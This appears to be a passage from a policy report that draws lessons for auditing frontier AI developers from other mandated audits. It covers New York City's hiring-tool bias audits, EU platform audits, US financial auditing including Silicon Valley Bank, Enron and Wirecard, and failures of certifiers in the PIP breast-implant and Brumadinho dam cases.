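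Legislators can supply the missing authority for the rest. NYU Stern wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework, which auditors could then apply. Anthropic similarly concedes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation. Until legislators act, an auditor could report both the 41 percent and the 18 percent and let officials decide whether either is acceptable. In Illinois, though, the auditor would first have to persuade the developer to allow the second test.

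## What happened when other algorithm audits were made compulsory?

Two earlier mandates have produced evidence about compulsory algorithm audits. New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and auditors published their first yearly reports on the largest online platforms under European Union law in late 2024. New York's rules specify the calculations auditors must perform but let employers judge whether they need an audit. In the EU, officials decide which companies need one, but auditors have had to interpret several of the law's duties themselves.

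### The arithmetic of a hiring audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

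The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains with a small example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, or 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. If the tool scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

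Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit that measures outcomes, unlike the Illinois audit, which checks conduct, but it sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer who published that figure could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might lose a discrimination case under another law.

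### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the students' findings and counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

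The study cannot establish that the employers without a posted report, about 95 percent of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When a report is missing, the employer may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, may have kept an audit private, or may have posted it where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

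The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so 5 percent is not an estimate for the whole city. But Gerchick and colleagues got a similar result from a much longer search. They looked for audits periodically for about 18 months and found them for roughly 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit with a low impact ratio, because it would give plaintiffs useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it.

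The law led some employers to stop using automated hiring tools in the city, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on whether human recruiters were fairer than the tools, and employers do not have to publish audits of their recruiters.

### What the published audits missed

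Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. They suspected that employers with poor results had withheld them, and interviews with auditors support this. Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53 percent of those audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is higher partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and one audit can contain more than a dozen ratios but needs only one below 0.8 to be counted.

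Many of these ratios are also unreliable because applicants often do not state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had provided it. The city's rules require auditors to report how many people were left out for this reason, but not to estimate how including them might change the ratios.

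Applicants of unknown sex could change the impact ratio a great deal. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 such applicants. If all 20 were women it rejected, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1. In general, if the tool selected *s* of *n* known women and the sex of *x* applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

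Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

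Some audits revealed nothing about the tool. The city lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant result, and 16 percent of the audit reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show little bias no matter how the real tool behaves.

The most useful finding for anyone writing an audit standard is that auditors interpreted even the formula differently. An impact ratio cannot be higher than 1, because the rules require auditors to divide by the highest rate. Yet 54 percent of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If auditors disagree about a single division, they will surely disagree about a term like "material deviation". The rules specified even less about other parts of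 the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors had to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Although the rules were vague, one auditor declared that tools had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm reported a failure. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights campaign group, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

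### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

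According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help with its reviews, but it mostly worked without that help. It took its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so it could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

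Complaints did not make up for the gap. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing its limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because, under this law, there would be little evidence of whether most employers were complying.

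Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients in November to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning is about the department's work in general, so it does not show that enforcement of the hiring law has improved.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

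The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of them, so there is no equivalent of null compliance. Article 37 requires each company to undergo an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors must assess compliance with all of the Act's obligations at "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

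The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements the Digital Services Act, sets the rules on audit methods. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), auditors must describe and justify their methods, set materiality thresholds, and explain the size and selection of their samples. The methods should include tests, which the regulation defines as measurements, experiments or other checks, including checks of algorithms.

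Auditors must also consider how they could reach a wrong conclusion. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists three kinds of risk described in the draft regulation. Inherent risk is the chance that a service like this one will break the rule, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it too. An auditor who finds that the first two are high should test more to reduce the third.

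For each audit, the auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires any opinion other than "positive" to include specific recommendations and a timetable. The company must then correct the problems and document how it did so. In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor's recommendations do not oblige the developer to do anything.

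Large accounting firms did much of the early auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four first-round reports covering August 2023 to June 2024. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG wrote the one on TikTok. All four followed ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard. The table shows how the auditors checked compliance with three duties that depend on algorithms.

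| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated; the platform shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
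| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political views | Confirmed that advertisers cannot select these categories | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks ads containing banned keywords |

The Act bans profiling-based ads when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY took this to depend on the user's stated age. Under that reading, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, and the auditor does not have to ask whether the company could have known the real age. For YouTube, EY looked at whether the platform could work out users' ages from other data. The Act does not define "reasonable certainty", so EY applied two different tests of the same duty.

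Solarova and colleagues also noticed that platforms seemed to fare worse when their auditors were candid about missing evidence. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not gather enough evidence, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without published statistics. With only four reports, this could be a coincidence, and the missing figures may be in confidential annexes that the researchers did not see. Still, this creates a bad incentive, because an auditor that checks thoroughly enough to discover what it cannot verify may give its client a worse result than one that does not check.

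### Opinions and official investigations

One way to test these audits is to compare them with the Commission's investigations. Sekwenz and colleagues mention proceedings against X over illegal content and risks to elections, against TikTok over elections, and against Temu over illegal products and addictive design. An investigation is not a finding of guilt, so only a final decision on the same duty, platform and period could show that an auditor was wrong.

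The timing suggests that the Commission was not relying on audits to find problems, since it opened its case against X in December 2023, months before the first audit reports. A second opinion on TikTok's protection of minors would have been especially valuable, but KPMG declined to give one because the Commission was already investigating, so its audit could not conflict with the Commission's findings on that subject.

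A deeper criticism is that auditors checked whether platforms had the right features more than whether those features worked. Earlier research on TikTok found that the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that TikTok explains its recommendations while users were still getting false explanations.

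Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. They have an interest in this proposal because they develop such methods themselves, but the TikTok example supports it well. They also accept that overly standardized audits would adapt poorly to different platforms and changing algorithms.

### What carries over to frontier AI

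The problem of coverage applies least to frontier developers. In Illinois, whether a frontier developer must have an audit depends on computing power and revenue, not on how the company describes its own decisions. Only a few companies are large enough to qualify, and people would notice if one of them published no audit summary. Developers still have an incentive to hide bad results, but it will probably affect what they redact more than whether they publish.

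Vague criteria will be at least as much of a problem in Illinois. Europe's auditors had a detailed regulation on method and an established accounting standard, but they still had to decide for themselves what "reasonable certainty" meant. Illinois has no such regulation, and many developers' commitments would fail the accountants' test for suitable criteria. The first Illinois audits will probably differ from each other at least as much as the European ones did.

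New York's experience also suggests that officials need the expertise to review the audits they receive. Illinois officials will get redacted reports on technical questions much harder than an impact ratio. If they check only that each report has arrived and contains the seven required items, they could easily repeat the result in New York, where the city found one problem among 32 companies.

The biggest difference from frontier AI is what outsiders can observe. A hiring tool may assess thousands of people a year, and anyone with the data can recalculate its impact ratios. Researchers can open an account on a platform and see what it recommends. They found the flaws in these audits through such checks. Rejected applicants can also complain, at least in principle, but the public would not notice if a frontier developer skipped a weapons test.

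Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. Even if a developer's models had a very high chance of causing a catastrophe each year, say 1 in 20, the company would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that its auditors had done their job. Auditors will have to judge the danger from indirect evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, and outsiders will have much more trouble catching their mistakes.

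## What do financial audits show?

Most proposals to audit AI developers are modeled on financial audits. Listed American companies have needed audited accounts since the 1930s. Their auditors belong to a large profession with detailed criteria, and a public body has inspected their work since 2002. Yet companies still sometimes collapse soon after an auditor approves their accounts.

### What a clean opinion covers

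Auditors give an unqualified, or "clean", opinion when they conclude that a company's accounts present its finances fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance, which falls short of certainty. At larger companies, auditors also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

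A clean opinion does not mean that the company is well managed or a safe investment. Auditors' main forward-looking duty is to consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can stay in business (remain a "going concern"), usually over the next year, and to disclose any such doubt.

Many people expect more from a financial audit than it provides. In 1974, Carl Liggio, a lawyer for the accounting firm Arthur Young, called the difference between what auditors and the users of accounts expect an "expectation gap". *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), from the accountants' professional body ACCA, reports a survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries, in which 55 percent agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job as they should. Only 34 percent chose the correct description of an auditor's role, but this figure probably exaggerates the confusion, because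 one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that accounts contain no material mistakes, when the auditor only gives an opinion on this.

People who work with accounts may understand audits better. A survey that included chief financial officers found that the gap had closed on some questions since 2001, including whether audited accounts are free of misstatements caused by management fraud (described in CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022).

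ACCA separates three problems that people often combine. The public may misunderstand what auditors do, auditors may fall short of their own standards, or the public may want auditors to do something the standards do not yet require. Better explanation would help only with the first. Regulators would have to enforce the standards to deal with the second and rewrite them to deal with the third.

### Silicon Valley Bank

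All three problems arose when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The accounting firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the bank's accounts on February 24, and California regulators closed the bank 14 days later. KPMG had also audited Signature Bank, which failed 11 days after receiving a clean opinion, as Senators Blumenthal and Johnson (2023) pointed out in a letter to the firm. First Republic Bank, another KPMG client, failed 62 days after receiving one.

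The most detailed account is *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets and had classified 46 percent of them as securities it would hold until they matured. Accounting rules let a company report such securities at roughly their original cost. If a $100 bond falls to $75 because interest rates rise, the balance sheet can still show about $100, as long as the company intends and is able to keep the bond. If the company sells part of the holding early, it has to mark down the rest.

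By March 2023 the securities had lost about $15 billion in value that the balance sheet did not show. Ninety-four percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9 they withdrew $42 billion and requested another $100 billion for the next morning.

The bank could therefore follow the accounting rules and still collapse in a single panic, much as an AI developer can follow its own framework and still have a dangerous model.

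KPMG also had to consider whether Silicon Valley Bank would survive. The firm reviewed 64 possible warning signs and initially decided that none applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025). Senate staff counted at least six that KPMG knew about. KPMG conceded that it should have noted the steep fall in the bank's share price, but called the omission a documentation error. It argued that the losses on the bank's securities would reverse over time and did not affect cash flows. That argument depended on the bank being able to keep the securities, which a run on deposits would prevent.

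KPMG stands by its audits, and the Senate staff took no position on whether the firm broke any auditing standard. The lead partner on the audit told the staff that judging a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not KPMG's responsibility, which is largely correct under current standards. KPMG also pointed out that bank regulators, whose job includes judging whether banks are sound, had not expected the three banks to fail.

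A warning in an audit report can mislead readers about the risks it leaves out. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Auditors Didn’t Flag Risks Building Up in Banks* notes that KPMG's opinion drew attention to possible losses on the bank's loans but did not mention the losses on its bonds. Readers could reasonably have assumed that an auditor who singled out one risk had considered the larger ones. An AI auditor who discusses a late document at length but never mentions a weak test of weapons capabilities could give the same impression.

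### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

The current American rules date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen staff met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's chief financial officer was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company, but they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015).

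A July 2002 U.S. Senate report explains the "Raptors", four arrangements that did much to bring Enron down. Enron owned investments that were losing value, so it set up separate entities that promised to cover the losses. To count as separate under accounting rules, each entity needed money from an independent investor. The chief financial officer's partnership put $30 million into each one and got it back within six months, with about $10 million in profit. After that, the entities owned little except claims on Enron's own shares, so if an investment lost $100 million, the entity owed Enron that amount but could pay only with Enron stock.

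Enron was in effect insuring itself, and it used the arrangement to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its earnings in one year. Andersen had accepted the accounting and helped to support the entities when they ran short of value, but it reversed its position in September 2001. In October Enron recorded a $710 million charge and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, partly because Andersen had concluded that one of the earlier accounting methods broke the rules.

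The consulting fees gave Andersen a motive to be lenient, but it might have been just as lenient without them, since the audit fee alone was large. Andersen's help with the Raptors is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest, because the firm was auditing accounting it had helped create.

Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Congress had meanwhile passed *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made four changes that matter here:

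- Auditors may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. They may sell others, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves in advance.
- The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, under Section 203, which McGraw Hill reproduces.
- Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year, and the auditor must report on them. Smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's part.
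- The PCAOB registers auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. Listed companies pay for it through a levy based on their market value.

These rules left some close relationships between auditors and clients intact. Audit partners must rotate off a client, but the client can keep the same firm, and KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank for 28 years. The partner who signed KPMG's 2021 opinion on Signature Bank became the bank's chief risk officer three months later.

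### What PCAOB inspectors found

Inspectors examine a selection of audits at each large firm every year and at each smaller firm at least once every three years. The most widely used measure of their findings is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors judged that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

The combined rate for the Big Four firms rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The table gives later figures for the six largest firms from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

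| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the 26 percent deficiency rate does not describe audits in general. The PCAOB (2026) also cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contained a material error. An auditor can reach the right conclusion without doing enough work. Still, firms with decades of experience, working under detailed standards, often failed to gather enough evidence. First-time auditors of AI developers will probably do worse.

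The rate for 2025 was 8 percent, but the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The post puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. However, inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a change in which audits they choose could explain part of the fall.

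The post suggests that the PCAOB or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it, may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. As evidence, it notes that the previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the latest ones had dates spread over nine weeks. The PCAOB also published an analysis of the improvement in 2025 but not in 2026. This evidence is circumstantial, and the law keeps the relevant discussions secret.

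The firms explain the lower rates more favorably. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, treats the lower rates as real progress. The PCAOB has not been lenient with every firm. Its inspectors still found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But the post's suspicion concerns the largest firms, which have the most political influence. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly, from 34 to 35 percent, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). That measure includes different firms and different kinds of findings, so it cannot show whether the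 improvement in the PCAOB's results is real.

### A regulator under pressure

Some of the doubts about the 2025 results concern the PCAOB itself. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, reduced its budget and required it to cut staff. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure in July 2025. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors that year, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

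The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans in June 2026 to change the inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represented investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has not abandoned new rules altogether. In November, the SEC approved an amended standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

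The Sarbanes–Oxley Act made this possible by giving the SEC power over the PCAOB's rules and budget. A levy on listed companies means the PCAOB doesn't depend on Congress for money, but it still needs the SEC's permission to spend it. A future government could weaken an AI audit regulator modelled on the PCAOB without repealing the law that created it.

### Whether the reforms improved audits

Deficiency rates cannot show what would have happened without inspections, so researchers have looked for companies that the rules affected differently.

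*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect only some of these auditors, because some governments, including China's, had kept its inspectors out. Auditors who could be inspected gave more going-concern warnings and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began. This is good evidence that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful, although countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

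Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the effect of oversight by using the fact that inspections reached different auditors and companies at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more but does not prove that the figures had become more accurate.

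*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly traded shares, because those below could delay complying with Section 404. The requirement led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small firms.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied small companies that were exempt from having an auditor report on their controls. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some wrongly reported that their controls worked, and failing to fix the weaknesses cost them an estimated $719 million in later earnings. The earnings estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies had misreported, so it is much less certain than the estimate of fees. Together,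 the two studies suggest that outside checks on controls can find real problems but can cost small companies more than they gain. The cost matters less for AI developers with over $500 million in revenue.

### Wirecard and evidence from the client

Strict rules do not help if auditors accept poor evidence. The European Union tightened its audit rules in 2016, limiting the other services auditors could sell and requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Four years later the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days. EY had given clean opinions on its accounts for about a decade.

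The missing money was supposedly in bank accounts in Asia that a trustee managed for Wirecard. The *Financial Times* reported that for at least three years EY did not ask the Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead. Confirming a bank balance with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients.

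An AI auditor would make the same mistake by accepting a spreadsheet of test results without checking the system that recorded them. But if the company controlled every computer involved, even an auditor who collected the logs directly would have no outside party, like the Singapore bank, to confirm them.

### From accounts to catastrophic risk

Financial auditing has a tested way to protect confidential information. Companies routinely show their auditors confidential contracts, forecasts and payroll records, and the public receives a short opinion. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers could share sensitive material on similar terms. AI auditors also face much the same conflicts of interest as financial auditors, since the client pays the auditor and can hire another one. The Andersen case supports barring auditors from reviewing work they helped to produce, a rule that AB 1405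 includes and the Illinois Act lacks.

Financial and AI audits are probably most alike in how they test internal controls. An auditor can check whether one person can change a payment record without approval, or whether one engineer can switch off a safety filter. Illinois requires an assessment of such controls. KPMG certified Silicon Valley Bank's controls over financial reporting as effective before the bank failed. Those controls can keep a company's figures accurate without stopping its managers from taking dangerous risks.

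The comparison between financial and AI audits is weakest where auditors have to judge danger. Accountants mostly examine transactions that have already happened, using criteria that standard-setters have refined for decades. They can often check a figure with someone outside the company, such as a bank or a customer. An AI auditor assessing catastrophic risk would have to judge what a model might do in situations that have not yet occurred, and no outside party knows the correct answer.

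The nearest equivalent in accounting is the going-concern review, which is also about the future and is one of the profession's weakest areas. James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, told Bloomberg Government that it is probably where accountants most show a "total lack of a spine". Part of the reason is that a warning about a bank may cause the run that destroys it. AI auditors would not face that problem, because a warning about a model does not make the model more dangerous, but they would still be telling a paying client something that could cost it a great deal of money.

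Regulators of financial auditors also have many more cases to learn from. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each Big Four firm, enough to detect a large change in the deficiency rate. Officials who reviewed only five audits of AI developers a year would find no deficient audits in about 22 percent of years if each audit had a 26 percent chance of being deficient, and in about 66 percent of years if the chance were 8 percent. If they found none in a given year, they would not know whether the auditors were good or the sample was too small to reveal their mistakes.

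## What do audits in aviation, medical devices, mining and nuclear power show?

Companies in several dangerous industries must satisfy an outside or delegated checker before they can sell a product or run a plant. When people die or fall ill anyway, courts and official investigators often reconstruct what the checker examined, in far more detail than an audit report contains. They have done so for failures involving breast implants, a dam, an airliner and a military aircraft. The causes differed, but in each case someone could have identified the danger beforehand from existing information. American nuclear power has a better record, and its inspectors work very differently.

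### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Under EU law, it could sell them only after a notified body had approved their design and the company's quality system. A notified body is a certifier that a government has designated, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

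The approved design specified a gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP used an unapproved gel in many of its implants, and French health inspectors discovered this only in March 2010. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. TÜV Rheinland never ordered an examination of the implants.

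French judges established that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, although the German courts had understood that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the auditors missed that PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left the Nusil figures unchanged, so anyone who compared purchases with production would have seen the problem.

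Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French judges concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and that asking Nusil about its deliveries would have confirmed it.

TÜV Rheinland argued that such a comparison was too complicated for a routine audit, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much each kind of implant needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. That fairly describes a full reconciliation, but an auditor hardly needs one to notice a year without any purchases. TÜV Rheinland also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' between 2002 and 2007.

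The European court ruled that a notified body, which certifies medical devices, has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. However, an auditor who examines very little will seldom find such evidence.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim of Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient whose lawsuit had led to the European ruling. In France, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company at fault for a limited period and awarded patients provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000. The Cour de cassation upheld a similar finding in 2023 but sent damages to another court, because the lower court had held the certifier responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began.

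The EU replaced its old medical device rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its product.

An AAL-3 audit of an AI developer would include a similar comparison, between the computing power the company used and the training it disclosed.

### The Brumadinho dam

The Brazilian mining company Vale stored waste from an iron ore mine behind a dam near the town of Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people. Brazilian sources often give 272, including the unborn children of two victims. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD (a separate company from TÜV Rheinland) had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), an article by the human rights group ECCHR.

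Vale's lawyers appointed a panel of engineers to establish the physical cause. In *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) concluded that the dam had liquefied, meaning that loose, waterlogged waste suddenly lost its strength and flowed like a heavy liquid. The slope gave way in less than 10 seconds, and about three quarters of the stored waste poured out within five minutes. The dam was steep and drained badly, so the water level inside it stayed high. It was slowly deforming under its own weight, and heavy rain in late 2018 weakened it a little further.

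The panel found no significant change before the collapse in readings from radar, survey markers and water-pressure gauges, or in a drone video taken a week earlier. Brazil's mining agency disagreed about the gauges, reporting that two of them had reached emergency levels on January 10, according to Digital Journal. Whichever account is right, an auditor who had signed off the previous September could not have used those readings and had to rely on calculation.

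A slope's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0, the slope is on the point of failing. In a 2018 review, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the kind of sudden failure that later occurred. Experts Vale consulted in 2017 had recommended at least 1.3. A slope with a factor of 1.3 can lose 23 percent (1 − 1/1.3) of its strength before it fails, but one with a factor of 1.09 can lose only 8 percent.

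TÜV SÜD's engineers therefore had the skill and data they needed, and they calculated a worrying number, but they still signed. In May 2018 one of them, Makoto Namba, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass, and that Vale would "as always" put them up against the wall and ask whether they would sign. Namba later told police that he had felt pressure from a Vale manager and feared losing the contract. Brazilian prosecutors also allege that Vale replaced another firm, Tractebel, after it refused to certify the dam.

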